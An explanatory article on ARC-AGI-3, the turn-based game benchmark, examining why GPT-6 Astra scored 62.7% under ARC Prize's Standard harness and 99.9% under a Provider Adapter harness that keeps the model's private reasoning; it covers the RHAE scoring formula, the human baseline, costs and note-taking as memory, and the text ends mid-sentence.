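# Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

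## The benchmark, its score and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is an AI benchmark of 135 small turn-based computer games that a model has to play without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded in 2024, released it in March 2026 as the successor to two benchmarks of static grid puzzles. At release, the best of four leading commercial models scored 0.5%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% with the foundation's own minimal test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100.00%.

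The two Astra scores differ by 37 percentage points, although the model and the games were the same. The score must therefore depend partly on the software that connects the model to the games.

### A game from the player's side

Each game has a four-character code for a name, since a descriptive title might reveal something about the game. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this. The player gets a grid of at most 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A person sees the grid as a picture, while software receives each cell as a whole number from 0 to 15, as specified in ARC Prize's *Game Schema*.

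ARC Prize's *Actions* lists the ways a player can act on the grid: four directional moves, a fifth action that varies from game to game (it might rotate an object or pick it up), a click on a chosen cell, an undo and a reset. Each game uses some of these. At each turn, the player is told which actions are available, but not what they do or which cells respond to a click. Nothing on the grid moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. After each action, the player receives the next state of the grid, called a frame, or a short series of frames if something moves across the screen.

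Every game has at least six levels, and tu93 has nine. The first level is a tutorial that random button-pressing sometimes solves. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, so a player who reaches level seven with no memory of levels one to six will struggle. The designers kept out letters, digits, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on knowledge that people hardly notice they have: objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, unsupported things fall, and some things on the screen pursue goals.

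In the benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation names four abilities that the games are meant to test:

- **Exploration**: acting in order to find out how the game works, since the information does not arrive by itself.
- **Modelling**: turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting**: working out what counts as winning, which no one states.
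- **Planning and execution**: finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and correcting it when the game responds in an unexpected way.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions a player needed with the number a person needed. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or retry a failed call to its provider without lowering its score. RHAE therefore measures how much experience of a game the player used, regardless of the cost of computing.

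The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines it in three steps. Let *a* be the number of actions the player took to complete a level, and *h* the human baseline for that level. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

with S = 0 for any level the player did not complete. A game with *n* levels, of which the player completed the first *k*, then gets the score

E = min[ (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), (w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ]

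where the weight *w* of a level is simply its number: 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. The second term in the brackets is a weighted average of the level scores. The first is a ceiling, which stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the finished ones. The total score is the plain average over all games in the set:

T = (E₁ + E₂ + … ) / number of games

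Suppose a player matches the human baseline on five levels of a six-level game but needs 60 actions on the last, where the baseline is 30. That level scores (30/60)² = 0.25. The level weights, 1 through 6, add up to 21, so the game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 × 0.25) / 21 = 16.5 / 21, or 78.6%. If the player had instead taken twice the baseline on the first level and matched it on the rest, the score would have been 20.25 / 21, or 96.4%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize trial and error more sharply, because a plain ratio would still give half the credit to a player who wasted half of all actions.

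The published definition is inconsistent in two places. First, the paper sets *n* at five but elsewhere requires at least six levels per game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* resolves this by using the level number as the weight, however many levels there are. Second, the equation as printed caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and the methodology page both give 1.15 as the maximum. The difference can affect scores near the top of the scale. If the player who needed 60 actions on the last level had been far faster than the baseline on the other five, the game score would be 89.3% with a maximum of 1.15 and 100% with the equation as printed. On either reading, fast levels can make up for a slow one, so a score close to 100% does not imply that the player matched people on every level.

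To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that pace would earn only (1/5)² = 4%. That is right for the level itself, but levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on level three also loses the chance to score on later levels, which carry more weight.

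The 62.7% score is therefore not the share of games solved, which would be 34 and a half of the 55 games. A player who finished every level of every game but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each would score about 62.7%. A player could also get that score without finishing any game, since completing five of a game's six levels at the human pace earns 15/21, or 71.4%. Real results combine extra actions with unfinished levels, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize records game completion separately from the score. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the results page for an Anthropic model, lists a score of 30.16% and a pass or fail for each of 25 public games.

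### Where the human baseline comes from

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public (486 by the paper's count) at a centre in San Francisco. They attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people tried each game. Each had one attempt, no instructions beyond the short prompt that models also get, and about 20 minutes before staff asked them to wrap up. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people independently completed all its levels.

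For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the upper median as the baseline. With either four or five finishers, that is the third-place count, whereas an ordinary median of four would fall between second and third. In the September post, the foundation describes the baseline as the median action count among players who completed the level. This is the same rule without the detail about even numbers, so the April paper and the Astra results use the same baseline.

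The scoring had changed earlier, though. At the launch in March, as The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1.0. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the median and a cap of 1.15 replaced these on 14 April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. In at least one level, a lucky early choice could produce an action count that later players could not match, and a person who easily beat the baseline on all levels but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both people and machines, so the change cannot explain much of the rise from under 1% in March.

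The median includes only finishers, which makes the baseline stricter than it sounds. Two of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 completed it, so the baseline for its last level rests on two players. Across the 25 public games, ARC Prize's published counts add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game complete. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A LessWrong commenter, momom2, had complained that the slogan "100% human-solvable" doesn't show how many people solve a game or what an average person would score, and called the metric close to p-hacking, which means choosing the analysis to suit the result. The 48% estimate supports the complaint about the average, but the accusation goes too far, because ARC Prize states the two-person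 rule openly and has released the human replays for the public games. Still, a score of 100% means matching the pace of a typical successful player on level after level, which is much better than the average tester did.

### Public and Semi-Private games

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 games in the Public set and read their code. ARC Prize does not use them for official scores because a developer could train a model on them or write software that already contains the answers. The foundation itself has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The Semi-Private set has 55 unpublished games, and both headline scores for Astra come from it. It is only semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending every frame to the company that runs it. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires these companies to retain none of the data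 but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. The remaining 55 games, the fully private set, are reserved for the foundation's prize competition.

Scores on the Public and Semi-Private sets are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. It wrote in its April paper that the private games are significantly more difficult, for people as well as for AI, but in its testing policy, which postdates the Astra results, it described the public games as harder. At least one model's results support the paper's claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 13.3% on the Public set with ARC Prize's software and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set.

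### What happens when a model makes a move

A language model takes in text and produces text, so other software has to do the rest, such as pressing a button. Suppose a model has reached the third level of tu93 and is about to step left.

The software first sends a **request**, one call to the model through its provider's API (the interface that lets other programs use the model). The input contains a standing instruction, some record of the game so far, and the current frame written as text. In the version ARC Prize printed in April, the standing instruction told the model that it was playing a game, that it had to win, and how to reply. It didn't mention mazes or guards.

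Models read and write text in units called **tokens**, and providers charge by the token. In ordinary English a token is often a whole short word, but OpenAI found that its models' tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, turns these grids into roughly one token per character. A full frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so it takes at least about 4,100 tokens. A move that sets off an animation can take several times as many.

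Full-size frames quickly fill the **context window**, the limited amount of text a model can take into account in a single request. OpenAI set the limit at 175,000 tokens in its July tests. Frames from 42 moves would fill that, leaving no room for reasoning. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the sixth level of another public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions alone. A long game therefore eventually exceeds the window, and the software has to omit or shorten some of the text.

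Having received the request, the model first generates **private reasoning**. This is text in which it works through the problem before answering: where the walls are, say, and whether a patrol will have passed by the time it gets to the corner. OpenAI does not show this text to the user. How much of it the model produces depends on the **reasoning effort**, a setting that for Astra has six steps: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. More effort usually means more tokens before each move, but it adds no game actions, so RHAE does not penalise it. (The 62.7% is from a run at max, the 99.9% from one at high.)

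The model then gives its visible answer, which must include a move and may include a remark about the state of the game. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the test software accepts either plain text that names an action or a small structured reply containing exactly one action. A step to the left would be ACTION3, and a click also needs two coordinates. The software passes the action to the game, collects the new frame and builds the next request.

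All the software in this loop is the **harness**. It builds each request, keeps or drops the history, supplies any tools, such as the ability to run code, and carries out the model's actions. By default ARC Prize supplies no tools. The word "harness" has caused some confusion because ARC Prize announced in the April paper that its official leaderboard would not use one, meaning one with strategies or tools designed for the games. Some software still had to send frames to the model and return its moves to the game. In September ARC Prize called its minimal version the Standard harness, to distinguish it from the Provider Adapter harness, with which Astra reached 99.9%.

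The choice of what to keep matters so much because the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output, are fixed in training and do not change while it plays tu93. A person who walks into a guard on move 40 remembers it on move 41, but for the model, move 41 is a new request. The encounter can influence the answer only if some trace of it is in the context, whether the harness sends that trace again or the provider restores it from an earlier request. The trace could be a frame from move 40, a remark in the visible answer, or the private reasoning. If none of these is in the context, the model has to learn about guards again. That takes extra actions, and the scoring formula squares the resulting loss of efficiency.

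## What ARC Prize measured

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra through the 55 Semi-Private games twelve times, once in each harness at each of the model's six reasoning efforts. It published a score and a cost for every run. The last column of the table is the adapter score minus the Standard score at the same effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap (points) |
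|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The model, games, human baseline and scoring formula were the same in every run. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a model also gets no tools unless its configuration file declares them. The two harnesses differed in how they handled the model's memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's private reasoning available between requests and used compaction to shorten conversations that grew too long. ARC Prize turned on both features together, so it is impossible to tell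 from the twelve runs how much each contributed.

The runs in each row used the same reasoning effort setting, but that setting does not fix the number of tokens the model uses. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may need to think more before each move, so two runs at high effort can involve very different amounts of reasoning.

### The gap at equal effort

The 62.7% score comes from the Standard harness at max effort, and the 99.9% score comes from the adapter at high effort. Each is the best of six runs in its harness, and they differ by 37.2 points. When both harnesses are compared at the same effort, the gap is slightly smaller at max, at 35.9 points, and larger at the other five efforts, reaching 80.5 points at low. The average gap over the six efforts is almost 54 points, so the headline scores don't exaggerate the difference between the harnesses.

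Nearly all of the variation in the gap comes from the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter scores range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so close to the maximum that they could hardly show any benefit from extra effort. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness with effort set to max.

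Astra's Standard score rose with each increase in effort from "low" to "max", but at "none" it scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low". Each game is worth 100/55, or about 1.8 points, so the 17.7-point difference equals nearly ten complete games. This result counts against any simple rule that more reasoning before a move leads to better play. With the adapter, "none" produced the lowest of the six scores, as one would expect.

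The 99.9% also shows that Astra finished every game, which can't be inferred from most RHAE scores, including the 62.7%. The longest public games have ten levels. Missing only the last level of a ten-level game would limit that game's score to 45/55, or 81.8%, and take a third of a point off the total, leaving at most 99.7%. A score of 99.9% could include an unfinished level only if a private game had more than 20 levels.

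### Cost, time and tokens

ARC Prize calculates costs from the provider's public retail prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with separate rates for text that OpenAI has stored for reuse. The adapter run was cheaper at every effort level, by 34% at max and 60% at medium. The six Standard runs cost $240,167 in total, and the six adapter runs cost $118,336.

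The adapter runs also cost less as effort rose, from $23,457 at none to $17,332 at max. More effort usually means more tokens before each move, so Astra must have saved tokens elsewhere, most likely by making fewer moves, since each move needs a new request that processes some of the history again. Standard costs also fell from medium to max, but the Standard run at low cost less than the one at medium, despite having the worst score of all. ARC Prize's limit on actions may be part of the reason, because a model that gets stuck on an early level uses up its actions there, and the run never adds the cost of later levels.

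Astra's best adapter run cost $342 per game, while ARC Prize put the cost of its human testers at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The foundation also estimated that the electricity equivalent of running a tester's brain cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that figure is hard to compare with a retail price, which has to cover far more than a provider's electricity.

The foundation also reported that, across the Public and Semi-Private sets and all efforts, adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster by total recorded time. They also used 49% fewer tokens "across the 167 game-reasoning pairs both harnesses solved". A pair is one game at one reasoning effort. The two sets contain 80 games, so six efforts make 480 possible pairs, and both harnesses solved 35% of them.

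The restriction to 167 pairs clearly applies to the token figure, which it directly follows. It may not apply to the speed figure. The Next Web took it to cover both, but ARC Prize's sentence could also mean that the 3.66 comes from all the runs, including games that Astra never finished. In that case, the figure would partly reflect how long the failed attempts lasted, and would be a weaker measure of how quickly Astra plays a game it can solve.

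The figure of 49% fewer tokens comes only from games that Astra solved in both harnesses. This leaves out the games where the loss of memory did the most damage, so the figure doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

Unfinished games probably account for most of the points Astra lost in the Standard harness. On the Semi-Private set, the adapter scores are too high for more than a few unfinished games per run. If the same was true on the Public set, the 167 pairs, about a third of those possible, include nearly everything Astra finished in the Standard harness. If Astra had finished most of its games but wasted moves, the share of finished games would be well above its average score. Instead, that share is below its average Standard score on the Semi-Private set, which was 44.7%. This comparison can't settle the matter, because the two numbers cover different sets of games.

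### Astra and the human baseline

ARC Prize compared Astra's action counts with a human baseline for one of the twelve configurations, the adapter at max effort, which scored 98.6% rather than 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize published no such comparison for the Standard harness. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the quotation doesn't include the harness or effort level.

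ARC Prize wrote in its summary that Astra beat the "median tested human". But the baseline covers only people who finished the level, who are probably better players than the rest, so the summary understates what Astra did.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) limits the 96% to levels that Astra completed, which agrees with the caption of ARC Prize's chart. This restriction makes little difference at a score of 98.6%, because Astra can't have left many levels unfinished. It could matter a great deal in the Standard harness, because a model that played a few levels very well and then got stuck would look superhuman if only completed levels were counted.

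RHAE leaves out most of Astra's lead over people because the score for a level is capped at 1.15. A player reaches that cap with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so one who is slightly quicker than a typical successful human can get the same score as one who needs half as many actions. On a level with a baseline of 30 actions, using 51.7% fewer means finishing in 14 or 15. The squared ratio would then be above 4, but the score would still be 1.15. The action counts show the full difference, which makes them the stronger evidence that Astra learns these games efficiently when its context is preserved.

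The result surprised the foundation, which had expected before the launch that models would remain less action-efficient than people and need much more exploration, even in games they eventually solved. It now describes a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. That would fit the suggestion that unfinished games lowered the Standard scores more than wasted moves did.

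### Single runs above the spending cap

Each score in the table comes from a single run, so the scores have no error bars and don't show how much a second run at the same setting would differ. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the noise in most evaluations is "within a few percentage points". That remark was about benchmarks in general, but it is a plausible guide here because a model that gets one wrong idea early in a game can lose most of that game's 1.8 points.

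Noise of that size could reverse the order of max and xhigh in the Standard harness, which are 3.4 points apart. It could also account for the whole spread among the adapter runs, so Astra's scores of 99.9% at high and 98.6% at max are not good evidence that it plays better at high. The gap between the harnesses is far too large to be explained by this noise, and the adapter scored higher at all six efforts. The adapter runs also support one another to some extent, since six separate runs at different efforts all scored above 96%.

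Astra's runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, which appears to conflict with ARC Prize's own rules. Its testing policy caps the cost at $10,000 per run and allows no single Semi-Private run to exceed that. The cap was still in the policy in November 2026, when the policy also described both harnesses and linked to Astra's results. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

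As written, the cap excludes all twelve runs, and ARC Prize has not announced an exception for Astra. One possible explanation is that the cap applies to what the foundation actually pays, whereas the table uses retail prices. The policy allows the foundation to accept API credits from AI companies if it discloses them, but does not specify how credits count towards the cap. Another possible explanation is that the rule is out of date. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had already stated that evaluating a high-reasoning model on the full benchmark would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

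Some runs went over the $10,000 cap, but enforcing it would, if anything, have widened the adapter's lead. According to the leaderboard notes, ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect when a model does not produce a full set of outputs. If it had stopped every run at the cap and applied that rule, the Standard runs would have lost more games because they spent money faster.

### Other figures in circulation

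Most of the other published scores for Astra are compatible with the table. The 63% in Forlini's article is 62.7% rounded. The 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch matches the adapter run at max effort. OpenAI's launch page gives each model's best score at any effort, which for Astra is the 99.9% at high. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched from one row of the table to another between the draft and the final version. Its comments to Forlini are consistent with this. The company called such adjustments normal, cited ARC Prize's 99.9% result and named the harness and the reasoning level among the factors that influence scores.

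ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. Exactly 99.95% would round to 100.0% at one decimal place, but a score just below it, such as 99.947%, rounds to 99.95% at two decimal places and 99.9% at one.

The remaining two figures, 99.99% and 66%, do not match ARC Prize's published results. Forlini reported that OpenAI's live page listed 99.99%, and The Next Web repeated this. The page kept changing after publication, so it may have listed that figure for a time, but a copy from 5 September has 99.9% in both the text and the results table. A score of 99.99% would also contradict ARC Prize's 99.95%. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, as The Next Web noticed. None of the twelve runs scored 66%, and it is too far from 62.7% to be the result of rounding. Chollet may have had an earlier or partial result in mind. The published table is the better source because it gives the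 effort and cost for each score.

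## Notes as memory in the Standard harness

In the Standard harness, Astra's private reasoning doesn't carry over from one move to the next. If Astra works something out on move 40 and needs it on move 41, it has to either write the conclusion in its visible reply or work it out again from the frames. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes this arrangement in detail, based on ARC Prize's code as of 21 September, 18 days after the foundation published Astra's scores.

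### One move, step by step

Suppose Astra has made 40 moves in a game and is about to make the next one.

1. The harness builds a request from the standing instruction, the earlier turns and the current frame. Each earlier turn consists of what the game showed and what Astra replied. With each frame, the model also learns which actions are available and which level it is on, but never its score.
2. Astra generates private reasoning.
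3. Astra writes a visible reply. It has to contain an action and can contain anything else that Astra wants to keep.
4. The harness finds the action in the reply and passes it to the game.
5. The harness adds the reply and the next frame to the record, without the private reasoning, and the cycle starts again.

According to ARC Prize's documentation, the harness prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid, rather than trying to interpret the reply. After a game over, the only valid action is a reset.

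Under the standing instruction printed in April, the harness carried out the last action named in the reply. A model could therefore discuss several moves before choosing one, but if it mentioned another move after its choice, the harness might have carried out that move instead.

### What counts as a note

A visible note is any text in the reply other than the action. It can include interpretation, while the raw record of the game contains only what happened. If a guard moves left each time the player does, the frames show both movements, but the model has the rule "the guard copies me" only if it wrote the rule down or works it out again.

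| Text | Where it comes from | Does the Standard harness send it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and actions | The game and the model's choices | Yes, until the record grows too long |
| Visible notes | The model's replies | Yes, until the record grows too long |
| Private reasoning | The model's thinking before each reply | No |

The Standard harness keeps a model's notes only in the replies where the model wrote them. When the harness drops the oldest messages from a long game, it drops the notes in them too. A rule from level one survives to level eight only if the model keeps repeating it in later replies. ARC Prize describes the notes as something a model can carry throughout a game, which is true only under that condition.

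Astra scored twice as high at the "none" effort setting as at "low", which may be because the harness keeps visible replies but discards private reasoning. At "none", Astra presumably does little or no private reasoning, so it has to do any working-out in the visible reply. At "low", some of that work would move into private reasoning and be discarded. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the lengths and contents of the replies at both settings.

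### Whether the harness changed over the summer

OpenAI's July account of the harness, from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, broadly matches this description. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them available to the model. Lencevicius found the same arrangement in the September code. Since it was in place before and after the Astra runs, it almost certainly applied to them too.

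The wording of the standing instruction is harder to establish. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* gave it as "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could infer from this that notes would be useful, but it wasn't told to write any. The version in the code of 21 September was much more direct: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply".

ARC Prize changed the wording at some point in those five months. Its 3 September description of the Standard harness mentions "notes it chooses to keep", which suggests that the invitation to keep notes was already there when Astra played, but a model could also have kept notes under the April wording. The foundation was discussing its methods that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about testing. Two versions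 of ARC Prize's documentation give different programs for starting the tests, so the foundation replaced at least part of the software, though it is unclear when.

This matters most for comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, both in what ARC Prize considers its standard set-up. If only Astra's instructions included the sentence inviting it to take notes, some of the increase came from that sentence.

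### What a conclusion leaves out

In an invented game that is not part of ARC-AGI-3, the player has to get through a door. On moves 9 to 11, the model pushes a block against three different walls, and the door stays shut. On move 12, it steps on a blue plate and the door opens. In its private reasoning, the model rules out the walls and considers whether the plate opens the door or the door opens by itself every 12 moves. It finds the plate more likely, writes "blue plate opens door" and walks through.

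On the next level, the model steps on a blue plate and nothing happens. The note is misleading because it presents a guess based on one observation as a fact. The alternative explanation, which is correct, was only in the private reasoning. The model can still see from the frames that the door opened on move 12, but it no longer has its reasons for pushing the block, and it may try the walls again. If that takes three extra moves on a level with a baseline of ten, the level score drops from 100% to 59%.

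A better note would have been "door opened once, move 12: plate or timer? Not the walls." This would have taken a few more tokens and no extra game actions. But the model has to choose what to write before it knows what the next level will require. To write down everything, it would have to copy its private reasoning into its reply on every move.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar case in a real game, ka59. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. On level two, it turned this belief into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. This doesn't prove that the harness caused the failure, since a model with all its earlier reasoning might have kept the same theory.

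ARC Prize said GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem, a failure to compress what it had seen. In the game ar25, it noticed that one object mirrored another but never settled on the idea, and kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's July account suggests another cause for this behavior. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to interpret the game from scratch each time, so it would probably keep reopening questions it had already considered. The two explanations are compatible, and the replays alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

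Removing a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation also makes it reason more. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of language models on multi-turn tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was kept and about 8,300 when it was removed.

### How much an invitation to take notes helps

Lencevicius tested ARC Prize's sentence about carrying context forward on a simple artificial task. A model saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out of ten options, after the harness had removed the turn that contained it. Without the sentence in its instructions, OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna was right in 7.5% of 200 episodes, about what guessing would produce. With the sentence, it was right in 28.5%. It usually failed to write the fact down, but in the 21.5% of episodes where its notes contained the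 fact, it always answered correctly.

Astra is a far stronger model, and the games contain many more hints about what is worth recording, so the 28.5% can't be applied to ARC-AGI-3. Lencevicius also ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, in a modified harness that summarised old turns when the record grew too long. The model averaged 63.1% with the invitation and 36.3% without it. Most of that difference comes from one game, ft09, where it scored 100% with the invitation and 18.1% without. An earlier run of ft09 without the invitation had reached 71.4% before it ended in an error, and counting that run instead would halve the difference in averages. The two conditions also allowed different amounts of space for summaries in ft09. The invitation probably helps, but four games with one counted run each are too few to estimate by how much.

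### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize highlighted how precise and dense Astra's notes were. Astra used them to track objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. Three of the four published examples come from s5i5, a game in which the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms.

At frame 219, Astra's note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" (the ellipsis is ARC Prize's). "L8" is level eight. "Hub q2" gives the rotation of a central piece, using an index that Astra invented; the "q" may stand for a quarter turn. The numbers 8 and 14 are colour codes, so "8↓" probably means that the colour-8 mechanism points down, and "14=1" that the colour-14 mechanism has a length of one. The same note contained a plan for three changes in sequence, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The order presumably matters, because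 Astra planned to extend the colour-8 mechanism and then shorten it again after retracting the colour-10 mechanism.

By frame 235, Astra had also recorded where the controls were: "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". To lengthen the colour-14 mechanism, it would click on column 59, row 11. With this list, Astra could carry out a step of a plan without searching the grid for the right control.

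The example from wa30 is easier to read. At frame 708, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player is at column 24, row 20, carries nothing and faces west. Frame 708 can hardly be the fifth turn of the whole game, so Astra must have restarted the count, perhaps at the start of a level or a plan. The note has 37 characters, while a full frame has 4,096 cells.

These notes all record the state of the game, a plan or the location of a control, and none contains a rejected hypothesis or the evidence for a rule. ARC Prize chose the examples to illustrate the notation, so Astra may have recorded hypotheses and evidence elsewhere. But this shorthand is more useful to a player who already understands the game than to one who is still working it out.

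The psychologist Gary Marcus has long advocated combining neural networks with explicit symbols, and he saw the notation as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called the robustness of this ability the key question, which can't be settled from a handful of selected notes. It's also unclear whether the notation causes the good play. Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter harness, which doesn't invite it to take notes, at least in the September code. The notation may mainly be something that compensates for the loss of Astra's reasoning.

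### Is note-taking part of the test?

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so bare for two reasons. Giving every provider's model the same interface makes the scores comparable. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model must decide what to preserve.

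The claim about information is right about the frames. Astra finished every game in its best adapter run, where it learned about the games from the same kind of frames. But the frames never contained the conclusions Astra drew while playing, and the Standard harness keeps those only if Astra writes them down.

Before releasing the benchmark, ARC Prize listed "memory compression (distilling past states into future decisions)" among the things it would be able to observe. By that description, choosing what to write down is part of the ability being tested. The benchmark paper doesn't include memory in its list of four abilities, although a model generally needs to remember a rule to plan with it.

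Comparing the model with people is awkward. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to give people and AI the same procedure, and it points out that its human testers had no scratch pad. They hardly needed one, because a person who rules out an idea on one move normally still remembers it on the next. But the model can reread exact copies of earlier frames, which no tester could do. The human equivalent of the Standard harness would be a player who forgets every thought after each move and has only a transcript of the game and some remarks. Nobody in ARC Prize's study played like that, so the human baseline doesn't show how well people would do under those conditions.

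OpenAI adds that it trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation. If so, Astra had little need during training to copy its conclusions into its replies, and its Standard score partly measures how well it adapts to an unfamiliar form of memory.

Any long game requires a player to decide what is worth remembering, and it is reasonable to test that. The Standard harness is peculiar in requiring the player to do this in writing after every move, before its reasoning disappears. This requirement mostly obstructs a test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level once OpenAI's features managed its context. But the notes may not account for all the points lost in the Standard harness, since the adapter also changed what happened to old messages.

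## Keeping private reasoning from one request to the next

Each request to a language model is independent by default, so during a game of several hundred moves, the harness has to include what came before in each new request. The Standard harness includes the earlier frames, actions and Astra's visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also includes Astra's private reasoning.

### Three moves, played twice

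In an invented example, Astra has reached move 40 in a maze, and a patrol is walking back and forth across the corridor ahead. In its private reasoning, Astra compares the last dozen frames and finds that the patrol repeats its path every six moves. It works out that it can get through by going right, right and then up. It rejects waiting because a second patrol is coming up behind. Its visible reply is "Patrol moving away, going right."

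In the table, F40 is the frame at move 40, R40 is Astra's private reasoning about it, and N40 is the visible reply, including the action.

| Move | Context with reasoning discarded | Context with reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Earlier frames and replies, F40 | Earlier frames, reasoning and replies, F40 |
| 41 | All of the above, N40, F41 | All of the above, R40, N40, F41 |
| 42 | All of the above, N41, F42 | All of the above, R41, N41, F42 |

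With its reasoning discarded, Astra can still see at move 41 that it moved right and that a patrol was heading away, but it no longer has the six-move cycle, the rest of the plan or the reason for not waiting. It has to compare the frames again, and this time it may miscount the cycle and decide to wait. At move 42 it has to compare them a third time.

With its reasoning retained, Astra only has to check at move 41 that the patrol's position matches the prediction in R40. R41 can be a single sentence, and at move 42 Astra goes up as planned. If the patrol had been somewhere else, Astra could have used R40 to identify which prediction was wrong.

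A fuller note, such as "Patrol period 6. Plan: right, right, up. Don't wait, second patrol behind", would have preserved most of what Astra needs from R40. How much Astra loses on any one move therefore depends on how good its last few notes were.

### OpenAI's two APIs

OpenAI offers developers two main ways to chain requests. In the older one, Chat Completions, the developer's software keeps a list of messages and sends the whole list each time. The API drops the model's private reasoning between calls. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) compares this to a detective who forgets the clues after leaving the room.

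The newer Responses API returns a list of separate items. A visible message is one item, a request to use a tool is another, and the private reasoning is an item too, so a later request can include it. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes two routes that suit a game harness:

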